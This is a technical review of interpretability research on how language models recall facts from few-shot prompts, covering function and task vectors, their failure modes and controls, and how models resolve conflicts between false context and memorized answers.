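The default settings were close to those of Todd and colleagues, with 2 or 16 heads in smaller models, 2 or 64 in larger ones, and the vector at normal strength. To find the best settings, the researchers tried eight head counts, from 2 to 1,024, and eight strengths, from 0.5 to 64. In every case they tried each layer and kept the best one, so a model with 32 layers had up to 2,048 combinations. They picked the best score on the same 50 test pairs, which probably makes the vectors look better than they are.

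The low totals may not apply to capitals, because most of the tasks are translation, and vectors for translating out of English worked poorly in many models. The paper shows the results for individual models as heat maps without numbers. Function vectors were especially weak in Gemma 2 27B, while task vectors worked fairly well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models responded better to function vectors than their base versions did, but worse to task vectors. The researchers compared how many layers and heads the models had, their vocabulary sizes and other design choices, but found no pattern that explained the differences.

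On the capitals task, GPT-J came close to its best accuracy with a vector from two heads. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had little effect until it included 128 heads, and accuracy kept rising up to 512, half of the model's heads. A sum over that many heads is closer to a whole-state task vector than to the output of a small specialised group. The Mistral result therefore still suggests that attention brings the relation to the final position, but not that a few heads do this.

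The maps of influential heads also differ between models. In GPT-J, the same few heads stood out on every task shown, as Todd and colleagues had reported. In Llama 3.1 8B, the influential heads changed from task to task, so using a single set of heads for all tasks may work better in GPT-J than in newer models.

Patching a whole residual-stream state instead of selected heads doesn't make every task transferable either. Nadaf patched these states between prompts with different wordings. On tasks that were easy to steer, patching at certain layers recovered the right answer completely, but on the hardest tasks it recovered nothing at any layer.

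### When the vector encodes a different operation

An informal experiment with calendar months shows how a function vector can pass the usual tests and still encode the wrong task. The experimenters gave Llama 3.2 3B demonstrations that shifted months by a fixed number, such as "March → June" for a shift of three. They built a function vector for each shift from 0 to 11 months, using Todd and colleagues' method, then repeated the process with demonstrations drawn from smaller sets of months.

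The vectors passed three checks:

- The model could do the task after demonstrations.
- Two vectors built from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.
- Adding the vectors to zero-shot prompts raised accuracy. Even for the worst set, it rose from 8% to 26%.

The experimenters then looked at the wrong answers. With vectors from the smaller sets, the model usually named a month next to the one in the query, whatever the intended shift. For February and a shift of three, it would answer January or March instead of May. To measure this, they calculated

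margin = share of correct months − share of months next to the query

They left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the correct month is the queried month or its neighbour. A margin of +1 means that the vector always produces the intended shift, and −1 means that it always produces a neighbour.

| Months in the demonstrations | Different months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Margin with the vector |
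|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

The problem wasn't visible in the average accuracy. A set of vectors that worked only for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 would be right in 3 of 12 cases, or 25%, almost exactly the 26% that the experimenters measured. None of the 672 settings of layer and strength they tried gave the faulty vectors a positive margin.

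The model had inferred the right shift, since it answered well after the same kind of demonstrations, even for months that didn't appear in them. The size of the shift must have reached the answer by a route that the vector didn't capture. The experimenters attribute the failure to the small number of different months in each prompt. But the four failing sets also consist of consecutive months, while the nine-month set doesn't, so either property could be the cause. The result comes from one model and one kind of task.

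For capitals, the obvious alternative operation is naming the largest city. The same check would use only countries where the two differ, such as Turkey and Australia:

margin = share of capitals − share of largest cities

Suppose a test covers 50 countries, and the capital is the largest city in 40 of them. A vector that encodes "largest city" would score 80% on capitals but have a margin of −1 on the other ten countries. This margin can be calculated from the existing answers, without new runs. The check seems worthwhile because Todd and colleagues' vector raised the score of Johannesburg almost as much as that of Pretoria. The demonstrations should also include unambiguous pairs such as "Australia → Canberra".

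### The vector as a single combined demonstration

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that even a well-made vector can't represent some tasks. They propose that a task vector acts like one artificial demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the real ones. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the vectors for the input and answer of demonstration i, and βᵢ is its weight, the artificial pair is

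x* = Σ βᵢxᵢ and y* = Σ βᵢyᵢ

They derive this for a simplified transformer with linear attention and no MLPs, trained on random linear regression problems. With one demonstration, the model's estimate of the mapping from inputs to answers is proportional to

W = y* x*ᵀ

For a new input x, the prediction is therefore Wx = y*(x* · x). Since x* · x is a single number, every prediction is a multiple of y*. This means that W has *rank one*.

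A rank-one matrix can't generally represent both a mapping and its reverse. Suppose a rank-one matrix W turns x into y and y into x. Both x and y are outputs of W, so both are multiples of the same vector, y*, and y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice returns x, so c² = 1. Then either y = x, which is copying, or y = −x, which the researchers compare to antonyms.

The test in Llama 7B used prompts that each mixed both directions, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the answer is "d". The table shows the percentage of correct answers with either ten demonstrations or a task vector made from such prompts.

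| Task | One direction, demonstrations | One direction, vector | Both directions, demonstrations | Both directions, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100 | 91 | 100 | 55 |
| Present to "-ing" form | 99 | 95 | 80 | 41 |
| Singular to plural | 88 | 78 | 76 | 51 |
| English to French | 83 | 84 | 54 | 35 |

In the letter task, the vector usually produced the right letter but often in the wrong case. It did much better on the two predicted exceptions, scoring 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms. The letter and "-ing" tasks are the best evidence for the limit, because demonstrations still worked well on them in both directions. On French, accuracy fell sharply even with demonstrations, so the mixed task itself may have been hard for the model.

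Taken literally, though, the rank-one limit is too strict. A rank-one map would turn Japan and Egypt into multiples of the same vector, so the model couldn't answer both Tokyo and Cairo, or even copy two different letters. Task vectors work for copying and for many facts, so language models must do something the simplified transformer doesn't. For capitals, they can use stored links, such as the one between Egypt and Cairo.

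The limit therefore doesn't rule out an ordinary country-capital vector, but it predicts problems with a mixed prompt such as "Japan → Tokyo, Santiago → Chile, Egypt →", where the model must work out the direction from the query. Dong and colleagues' two-way tests include no factual relations.

A second experiment compared the vector with one real demonstration in Llama 13B. On a group of knowledge tasks, accuracy was 6.9% with neither, 68.8% with the vector and 69.5% with one demonstration. We would expect such similar scores if the vector acted like a demonstration. But on linguistic tasks, accuracy was 85.2% with the vector and 56.2% with one demonstration. This gap doesn't refute the proposal, because a combined demonstration could be clearer than any single real one, but it does make accuracy a weak test of the proposal.

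The researchers also inserted a separate vector at every arrow in a few-shot prompt, to give the model several artificial demonstrations. With four real demonstrations in the prompt, this raised accuracy on two-way tasks from 70.4% with a single vector to 72.5%, and on knowledge tasks from 88.7% to 89.6%. If a shortage of artificial demonstrations were the main obstacle, the gain on the two-way tasks would probably have been larger.

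### Heads whose output doesn't transfer

An attention head can matter for a task and contain readable information about it without transferring that task to another prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in 7-to-8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. The tasks were arithmetic, comparing numbers, classifying numbers as odd or prime, and calculating with dates and times. Questions about capitals were used only as a comparison, so the transfer results don't cover factual recall.

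Quirke first removed heads to find which ones a task needed, then trained simple classifiers to identify the task from their outputs. Next, he removed a head and restored its original output at some positions to see whether performance recovered. Finally, he moved the head's output into a prompt for a different operation.

Quirke tested whether one head in Qwen2.5 carries the operation in time calculations, such as "add". Restoring the head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing it. When he moved its output from a prompt that added hours to one that subtracted them, the first prompt's answer became about 3.4 times as likely. But when he took the output from another prompt with the same operation as the target, that prompt's answer became about 3.8 times as likely. The head had evidently moved general information about the source prompt, not the operation.

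Eight attention heads or groups of heads passed the repair test at the prompt's tokens, but none transferred the operation cleanly. Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The test covered only attention heads, so other components could still carry the operation.

The method can detect a transferable signal in some settings. A function vector raised Qwen's success rate on comparisons from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but with the same vector the rate stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

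This difference may explain why the task heads of Kahardipraja and colleagues transferred so well. The researchers inserted the heads' outputs after biographies without a question, so there was no competing request. The bare prompt "Egypt →" also leaves the relation open. A vector that produces "Cairo" there might have no effect on "The currency of Egypt is", even if it encodes the relation "capital of".

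Function vectors can also fail on tasks that a model performs correctly after demonstrations. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested GPT-J and Qwen3 4B on finding the negating word in a sentence, such as "not", and on identifying the words it negates. They kept only sentences the model handled correctly after ten demonstrations. Function vectors reached about 80–90% on the first task but only 0–50% on the second. Answers to the second task often have several words and depend on the structure of the sentence, so a signal that works for short answers, such as the names of capital cities, may not be enough.

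### Why a vector stores single facts poorly

A function vector for capitals supplies only the relation, and the model still retrieves each capital from its weights. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested whether a vector can supply the fact itself. It used facts about an imaginary user, such as "My dog's name is Pepper", which the models couldn't have learned in training.

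For each fact, Jumle ran Qwen3.5 2B and 9B on a few follow-up messages, with and without a statement of the fact before them. He averaged the difference between the internal states and added it at three late layers in a later conversation that no longer contained the statement. He did this only when the later conversation resembled the original one.

With the vectors, the models used the fact correctly in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96–98% when the statement was in the prompt. Increasing the vectors' strength made the models mention the fact more often but not use it properly. When asked for the dog's name, a model would repeat "Pepper" over and over. The vectors never improved accuracy on yes/no questions such as "Is my dog called Pepper?", even though the models reached 94% with the statement in the prompt.

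Jumle attributes this to the difference between attention and a fixed vector. If the statement is in the prompt, attention can retrieve "Pepper" when it is needed. A stored average is the same for every question, so it keeps only what all the questions have in common. Consistent with this, the logit lens showed "Pepper" among the vector's top ten words only in roughly the last sixth of the network, just before the model outputs its next word.

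A separate test in two small Qwen models supports the explanation. Jumle gave a model a prompt with the name Rocky and patched in states from the same prompt with the name Pepper. Patching at the position of the name switched the model's preference completely, while patching at the word "dog" in the question had no effect. The model therefore gets the name from its position in the statement, and adding a vector elsewhere doesn't recreate the information there.

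By the same reasoning, a fixed vector suits a relation much better than a fact. The relation "capital of" is the same for Egypt, Japan and Chile, so averaging over countries preserves it, while the link between Egypt and Cairo is useful for only one query. But Jumle added his vectors at many positions in late layers, whereas Todd and colleagues added theirs at the final position in an earlier layer, so the two methods aren't directly comparable. Jumle's design may have caused some of the repetition.

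A vector's contents also depend on what researchers subtract to make it. Jumle stored the statement "I can't stand jazz music" in several ways. When he subtracted the state for a statement of the opposite preference, replies moved away from jazz. When he instead subtracted the average state for similar statements about other kinds of music, or the state without any statement, the vector kept the topic but lost the dislike, and the model tended to recommend jazz.

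The same issue affects Nadaf's vectors for capitals, which come from subtracting zero-shot states from few-shot ones. The difference contains everything the demonstrations add, including the format and the type of answer. Subtracting states taken from prompts about currencies instead would remove more of what the two tasks share and leave mainly what distinguishes capitals from currencies.

### Controls for a claim of restored recall

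Any added vector disturbs the model, and the disturbance alone could change its answer. To measure this effect, researchers can add random vectors of equal size at the same layer and position, as Jumle and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* both did. Quirke used random vectors of matched size when adding directions for arithmetic operations. But random vectors aren't a sufficient control, because they lack the structure of real ones. In some tests in the experiment with months, thresholds based on random data were too low or too high by a factor of more than 100, compared with those based on real vectors with shuffled task labels.

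Adding another relation's vector is a stricter comparison. If a currency vector makes the model answer "Cairo" almost as often as a capital vector does, the effect must come from something the vectors share, such as the signal to give a short answer. Jumle made a similar comparison by adding the vector for a different fact, which never produced the target. The shuffled labels in the month experiment serve the same purpose by pairing each shift with another shift's vector. Quirke's comparison with prompts for the same operation also separates the effect of a particular task from that of general context.

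The test should also use held-out subjects, which appear in none of the demonstrations used to build the vector. Todd and colleagues averaged over 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, and a thousand country-capital pairs can cover every country several times. Traces of "Cairo" in the average couldn't link it to Egypt, but they could make Cairo more likely than a capital that never appeared. Yanaka and Yamamoto used different combinations of words in their training and test sentences, which separates the two less strictly because individual words can recur. In the month experiment, the experimenters tested the vectors from smaller sets on all 12 months, including those not demonstrated. The September–December vectors had a margin of −0.94 overall and −1.00 on the four demonstrated months, so unfamiliar months can't explain their failure.

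Finally, researchers should include facts that the model doesn't know. If a vector improves accuracy on these too, it must be helping the model guess or leaking information about the answers, since there is no stored fact to recall. Todd and colleagues, like Yanaka and Yamamoto, used a ten-demonstration filter that removes such cases. The models knew none of Jumle's facts about an imaginary user, but he deliberately put those facts into the vectors. Researchers could use Calderon and colleagues' test to sort ordinary facts into stored and missing ones before adding the vector. A vector that restores recall should raise accuracy on the stored facts and leave accuracy on the missing ones at the level of guessing.

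## When the prompt contradicts what the model has stored

The prompt "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, Egypt →" is consistent with the answer the model has stored, Cairo. In a *conflict experiment*, researchers instead put a false claim in the prompt and record whether the model gives the *memorized answer*, stored in its weights, or the *in-context answer*, written in the prompt.

A false claim about the queried fact gives the model a wrong answer to copy. If a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for Poland's capital, the model can answer either London or Warsaw. False demonstrations, by contrast, are about other items. "Japan → Santiago, Chile → Tokyo, Egypt →" contains two errors but doesn't state a capital for Egypt, so any harm to the model's recall must be less direct.

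### False demonstrations and the late layers

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, traced the effect of false demonstrations through the layers of 11 models. They used 14 text classification datasets, including sentiment and hate speech detection, and swapped the labels consistently within each prompt, for example by labeling every positive sentence "negative" and every negative sentence "positive". With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower after swapped labels than after correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label assigned by the swap, so it was following the false pattern and not just guessing.

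In the early layers, the logit lens gave about the same accuracy for correct and false demonstrations. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on almost every dataset. After that, accuracy rose with correct demonstrations and fell with false ones, so when the demonstrations were false, reading the answer at layer 16 of 28 was more accurate than running the whole model. Halawi and colleagues call this late drop in accuracy *overthinking* and found it in all 11 models.

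The early success seems to depend on stored knowledge. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one sentiment task, GPT-J's middle layers no longer beat chance after false demonstrations. The model learned what "positive" means during training, but it can get the meaning of "A" only from the prompt.

To find the components responsible, they zeroed either the attention heads or the MLPs in the late layers. The table shows average accuracy (%) after false demonstrations. The standard error is about 1.5 points.

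| Model | Intact | Late heads removed | Late MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

Late attention clearly causes much of the harm in GPT-J, but removing it did nothing for GPT-NeoX.

The researchers then looked for *false induction heads*. Instead of matching identical tokens, as ordinary induction heads do, these heads match the query with earlier inputs of the same class. They attend to the labels of those inputs and raise the labels' scores, even if the labels are wrong. The score for the matching is

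PM = S − D / (k − 1)

where S is the head's attention to labels that follow inputs of the query's class, D is its attention to all other labels, and k is the number of possible labels. A head that attends equally to every class scores about zero.

Halawi and colleagues picked the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J on a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals. Across the 14 real datasets, zeroing them reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations by 38.9% on average, and barely lowered accuracy after correct ones. Removing five random heads barely helped. When only half of the demonstrated labels were false, removing the same top-scoring heads closed about 15% of the gap. The rest of the gap may come from heads the score missed, or from damage caused by the zeroing itself.

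### Demonstrations that all have the same label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested prompts in which all eight demonstrations have the same label, such as "cat", and the query describes a dog. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters got 0–12% of such queries right, compared with 51–86% when the demonstrations used both labels equally often. Placing a single correct demonstration last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while placing it first had no effect.

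Liu then patched Pythia-1B, replacing the outputs of selected heads with their outputs from a run on the same query with balanced labels. Patching four of the model's 128 heads recovered 87.6% of the gap in the probability of "dog". But zeroing the heads that most directly favoured the repeated label, one of which was among those four, didn't reduce the error, and it lowered accuracy on the balanced prompts. Patching the four heads can therefore largely correct the mistake, but the model apparently doesn't need them to make it. The balanced prompts contained the label "dog", so the patched outputs may just have introduced that word into the run.

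In Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for nearly all dog queries at layers 9–11, whichever labels the demonstrations had. By layer 14, this share fell to 0% for prompts that used only the label "cat". Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overwrites it. However, the test scored only dog queries, so middle layers that favoured "dog" for every input would give the same result. Halawi and colleagues balanced the classes, so their experiment is better evidence of a late override.

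### What carries over to facts

Both papers study classification, and the copying they describe doesn't fully apply to factual recall. In a list of countries and capitals, every input belongs to the same class, so a false induction head at the last arrow might attend to both "Tokyo" and "Santiago" and promote both. It could do the same when the pairs are correct, so copying alone can't explain why false pairs harm recall more than true ones.

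Halawi and colleagues suspect that only a model's later layers represent whether a demonstration is correct, and that late attention heads respond to this information. If so, false demonstrations should do more harm when the model has stored the correct answers. Yuan and colleagues found that pattern in LLaMA-65B, which fits the proposal, but neither team looked for false induction heads in factual prompts.

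Liu's results also suggest that models treat labels and facts differently. When the demonstrations used five nonsense words as labels, four models put 42–67% of the probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Models don't limit themselves to the demonstrated capitals in this way, since they still answer Cairo when it isn't among them. Repetition may explain the difference. With five words for eight demonstrations, some words appeared twice in every prompt, and such repetition activates the label-copying heads that Gao and Gao found.

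The late override is more likely to generalise. *Memory vs. Context?* applied the logit lens to 31 models, using prompts that contained a false statement about a capital. The gap between the true and false answers widened decisively only in the second half of the network, whichever answer the model favoured.

### One false statement about a capital

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with each other's capitals to produce 62,992 prompts. Each prompt stated a false capital and then asked for the country's capital. They tested Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and the GPT-2 series, and counted how often the generated sentence contained the true capital and how often it contained the false one.

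Larger models gave the memorized answer more often. Models of the same size also gave it more often for countries that appeared more frequently in the training text, as we would expect if they had stored those capitals more firmly. Models were more likely to repeat the false capital from the prompt when it was a city that appeared rarely in the training text, such as Palikir, than when it was a common one, such as Beijing.

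The researchers used direct logit attribution to find heads that favoured one answer over the other. A *memory head* increases the memorized answer's lead over the in-context answer, and an *in-context head* reduces it. They then multiplied a head's output by a constant:

aₗⱼ′ = α aₗⱼ

Multiplying a head's output by α = 1 changes nothing, α = 0 removes the head's contribution, and a negative α reverses its effect. As a made-up example, suppose a memory head adds 2 points to Warsaw's lead over London. Removing the head lowers that lead by 2 points, while setting α = −0.7 lowers it by 3.4, because the head now subtracts 1.4 points instead of adding 2.

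Pythia-1.4B originally gave the in-context city in 26% of cases and the memorized city in 43%. Scaling head 7 in layer 15 by −0.7 raised in-context answers to 86.2% and reduced memorized answers to 4%. Scaling the same head up raised memorized answers only to 50%. Scaling up an in-context head in layer 19 raised in-context answers by about 12 percentage points.

Changing a single attention head could therefore make the model follow the prompt, but not reliably ignore it. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough to strengthen recall, because MLPs hold much of the model's factual knowledge.

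The memory head doesn't seem to track truth in general. When the researchers decoded the main directions its weights can write to the residual stream, many of the top words were geographical. On CounterFact, a dataset with many kinds of facts, the same intervention reduced both memorized and in-context answers and increased invalid ones.

### Size, frequency and wording in 31 models

*Memory vs. Context?* repeated the behavioural tests on Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models. It covered capitals and five other relations: athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters, companies' founders and countries' official languages.

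Larger models again tended to prefer the memorized answer. The rank correlation with size was 0.48 for capitals, 0.43 for official languages, and about 0.8 for four other relations. For some relations, this is partly because small models often hadn't memorized an answer. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test because models above about 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of them.

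The effect of a country's frequency was less consistent. It met the paper's criteria in 17 of the 31 models but disappeared in Qwen3-32B, the largest one. Newer models train on far more text, so they may store even obscure capitals firmly. The frequency estimates may also be wrong for these models, because Qwen3's training data isn't public and the paper used general word counts instead.

Post-training did not consistently raise or lower the share of memorized answers. On capitals, it raised the share by 41 percentage points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3, but lowered it by 14 points in the Reasoning versions and by 10 points in Qwen3.

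The wording of the query often mattered more than any of these factors. With the same false statement in the prompt, Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital a higher probability than the false one in 0.0% of cases after a question, in 71.0% when it had to continue "The capital of Poland is", and in 95.0% when it had to continue "Of course, the capital of Poland is". That is a swing of 95 points, while the largest swings in GPT-2 models were only 7–16 points.

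One possible explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that a question directly after a statement resembles a reading exercise, while "Of course" suggests common knowledge. Simple copying doesn't explain why Qwen3-14B followed the false statement much more after the question. An induction head should promote London most strongly after "The capital of Poland is", because those words exactly repeat the start of the false statement.

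Other changes to the prompt had large effects as well:

- Stating the false capital twice made every Pythia model prefer it in 85–97% of cases.
- Changing "is London" to "is not London" lowered the preference for London by 42 points in Pythia-12B but hardly affected the 160-million-parameter version.
- Replacing the statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim increased in-context answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

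One test nearly combines a conflict with demonstrations. The researchers inserted true statements about other countries' capitals between the false statement and the question. In nearly all Pythia sizes, these statements reduced the share of in-context answers. The distance between the false statement and the question can't explain this, because 128 tokens of prose about plant cells had the opposite effect in larger Pythia models, raising the share from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B.

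The true statements may have made recall easier, as correct demonstrations do. They may also have weakened the copying of "London" by adding other cities for attention heads to copy. The prose result is also hard to generalise, because the same text lowered in-context answers by 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model.

### Heads that favour facts or heads that suppress copying

A head that makes Warsaw more likely than London may be promoting Warsaw or suppressing London. If it suppresses London, it might do so because London is the wrong answer, or only because the word has already appeared in the prompt. This is the main disagreement about what such heads do.

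*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts that state a false fact and then repeat the sentence up to the answer, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". It found that two heads in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, favour the true answer. Both attend from the final position to the false answer, "Google". *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the finding that such heads work mainly by lowering the false answer's score, with little effect on the true answer's.

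*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes the main role of the same layer 10 attention head in GPT-2 small as *copy suppression*, which means lowering the score of a word that the model would otherwise copy from earlier in the text. On this account, the head needs no information about who developed the iPhone.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested the two accounts against each other. They first repeated the intervention of Ortu and colleagues, which multiplies the two heads' attention from the final position to the stated answer:

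A′ = αA

This intervention changes only what a head takes from one word, whereas Yu and colleagues scaled the head's whole output. With α = 1, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 412 of 10,000 prompts. That rose to 5,032 with α = 5 and 5,274 with α = 10. Applying the intervention to random heads from the same layers had little effect at these strengths.

Next, they replaced the false statement with a true one, making the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should make no difference here if they suppress only false claims, but it should make the model give the correct answer less often if they suppress copying in general. Accuracy fell steadily as α increased. GPT-2 small's accuracy was below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at α = 10, and when it failed, it mostly continued with "the" or "also".

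This is good evidence for general copy suppression. True statements survived the intervention better than false ones, but a head wouldn't need to recognise falsehoods to produce this difference. When the statement is true, the model can still recall "Apple" after the heads have suppressed the copy. A small additional bias against false statements would produce the same difference, so the experiment can't exclude one.

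The dataset also exaggerates how much recall the heads restore. In 62% of the prompts for GPT-2 small, the subject contains the answer, as in "Apple A5 was developed by". With α = 10, the model gave the true answer in 71% of these cases but in only 23% of the others. Much of the apparent recall may therefore be copying from the subject's name. Dotsinski and colleagues also found that, without the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although the original study was meant to include only facts the model knew.

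Copy suppression could explain Yu and colleagues' memory head too. Their attribution measured Warsaw's lead over London, which a head can increase by either promoting Warsaw or suppressing London. If the head normally suppresses London, reversing its output would promote London, which fits the rise to 86.2% in-context answers. The geographical words are consistent with both explanations, since a head that suppresses city names also has to write to geographical directions. Measuring the head's effect on Warsaw and London separately would distinguish the two.

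Copy suppression would help in an ordinary few-shot prompt, because a head that lowers the scores of Tokyo and Santiago leaves Cairo's score unchanged. The head would improve recall without encoding the relation or the fact.

But the same heads don't control every kind of conflict. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head that promotes the false answer when the answer is a place and the true answer when it is a language. Dotsinski and colleagues found much less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B, where one head strongly promoted the false answer but support for the true answer was spread over many heads. They also found that rewording the second sentence as a question reduced the false answer's score. The question format had the opposite effect in Qwen3-14B, so neither result gives a general rule about wording.

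### Attention models and Mamba models

Copying from the prompt depends heavily on attention, so a model without attention might resolve conflicts differently. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared Pythia models with Mamba state-space models of roughly the same size. Both families had the same training text and tokenizer.

They used 111 facts, half of them about capitals. In each prompt, they placed a false statement about one of these facts among unrelated true statements, in a text of 9 or 31 lines. Varying the length and the position of the false statement gave 666 prompts per model. The table shows the percentage of the time each model repeated the false statement. The last two columns cover only the longer texts and facts that both models in a pair could recall without any text.

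| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia, all facts | Mamba, all facts | Pythia, known facts | Mamba, known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 97 | 64 | 92 | 32 |
| 1B / 790M | 98 | 81 | 94 | 51 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 97 | 28 | 97 | 26 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 98 | 85 | 95 | 75 |

At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the planted falsehood on 650 prompts and Mamba on 566. The gap remains when both models have the fact stored, so a difference in stored knowledge can't explain it. The comparison excludes a smaller pair of models because they often couldn't read the planted statement.

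The larger Mamba models could usually retrieve a statement from the text. When the statement was true and concerned a fact the model didn't know, Mamba-790M answered correctly in all 14 cases and Mamba-2.8B in 7 of 8. But these are few cases, and a model might retrieve a statement less reliably when it conflicts with a stored fact. Mamba-2.8B repeated a false statement less often in longer texts (76% compared with 94%), and less often when the statement was in the middle of the text than at either end. This suggests that the model's fixed-size state sometimes failed to retain the statement, which would make Mamba look more resistant to falsehoods than it is.

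The type of fact also mattered. Across the four pairs, Mamba models repeated 67% of the false capitals in the longer texts but only 35% of the false authors, perhaps because the models associate books very closely with their authors. Pythia repeated at least 83% of the falsehoods for every type of fact.

Pythia-1.4B repeated the false answer in 97% of cases in Sadi and colleagues' experiment but in only 26% of Yu and colleagues' cases, so these results don't show that attention makes models follow a prompt unconditionally. The two experiments used different facts, scoring and prompts. Sadi and colleagues began each prompt with two worked examples about invented facts, which instructed the model to answer only from the text. Those examples are demonstrations, and they may have led Pythia to take its answer from the text instead of its weights. Running the same prompts without them would show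 how much they contributed.

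## Small trained models and proofs

When researchers test a model such as GPT-J, they don't know exactly which facts it has stored, how its training text worded them, or how many lists like "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago" that text contained. If the model completes "Egypt →" with "Cairo", it may have learned to continue such lists by seeing many of them in training, or it may have a more general way of working out a relation. Some researchers therefore train small models on data they generate themselves. They decide which facts the model stores, keep a prompt format out of its training, and hold back some subjects for the test. If the model is simple enough, they can also prove what training will do to it.

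This control makes the experiments less realistic. The smallest of these models have one or two layers, their "countries" are arbitrary tokens, and each answer is a single token. Such experiments can show that a mechanism is possible, and sometimes that training produces it, but not that larger models use it.

### Facts without a way to infer the relation

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, asked whether a model that has learned facts from descriptions can recall them when prompted with bare pairs, an ability they call *contextual recall*. In their example, the prompt pairs Niagara Falls with Canada and the Colosseum with Italy, then ends with the Parthenon. The model should answer Greece, although the prompt doesn't specify that the answer is a country rather than, for example, a year of construction.

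They invented 256 subjects and gave each one eight attributes, one for each of eight types equivalent to country, year built and so on. The training text was strings of tokens modelled on short encyclopedia entries. Each string gave up to five facts about one subject, with 80 filler tokens between the subject and each attribute. No token named the attribute type, but each type had its own pattern of which filler tokens tended to follow which. The model could therefore identify the type from the filler, much as a reader can tell from the phrasing of a sentence that a place name is coming.

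A two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer learned these facts well. It first learned to give an attribute of the right type, and later to give the right attribute for the subject. However, its accuracy on bare pairs was close to zero.

Vasudeva and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the filler and can't infer the attribute type from examples. The unfamiliar format could also explain the failure. In the training strings, filler always followed a subject, so the model wasn't trained to produce an attribute directly after a subject. No training string moved from one subject to another, either.

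The researchers then trained the model further, a step called *fine-tuning*, on bare pairs from half of the subjects, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Afterwards the model also performed well on the other half, whose attributes had appeared only in the original strings. Fine-tuning had therefore taught it a new way to retrieve facts it already stored.

In another version, the fine-tuning prompts kept one to five filler tokens between each subject and its attribute. These were too few to identify the type reliably, so the attributes earlier in the prompt were a better guide. The model still learned to answer bare pairs about held-out subjects, even though it wasn't fine-tuned on that format, and it needed about as many fine-tuning subjects as before.

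GPT-J can recall facts from bare pairs without any such fine-tuning. Ordinary training text contains tables, lists and quizzes, which may give a model the same practice. So the result shows only that descriptions of one subject at a time were insufficient here, not that pretraining is insufficient in general.

Vasudeva and colleagues also looked for an internal representation of the attribute type. At the last token, the outputs of the second layer's attention formed clusters, one for each type, and the clusters became more distinct as the number of demonstrations grew. The first layer's outputs formed no such clusters. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers averaged the second-layer outputs for each type and replaced the output in a new run with a mixture:

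(1 − β) v_old + β v_new

Here v_old is the average for the type shown in the demonstrations, and v_new is the average for another type. As β rose from 0 to 1, the model's preference moved from the subject's old-type attribute to its new-type attribute. These averages work much like function vectors, but in a model where the researchers know every stored fact.

How well the saved vectors worked depended on the original training text. When the filler patterns for different types were more alike, changing the answer took a much larger β, even though the model recalled facts from demonstrations about equally well. Models with similar few-shot accuracy can therefore differ in how well a saved vector works, which may be one reason function vectors work so unevenly across large models.

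### Two heads that narrow down the answer

To explain how this could work, Vasudeva and colleagues designed the weights of an even simpler model by hand. It has a single layer of attention and no MLP, and its training strings contain a token that names the attribute type. Two of its heads choose the answer. The *relation head* attends to the type token and raises the score of every answer of that type. The *subject head* attends to the subject and lowers the score of every answer that doesn't belong to it. The score of a possible answer u is then

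score(u) = [u has the right type] + [u belongs to the subject] − 1

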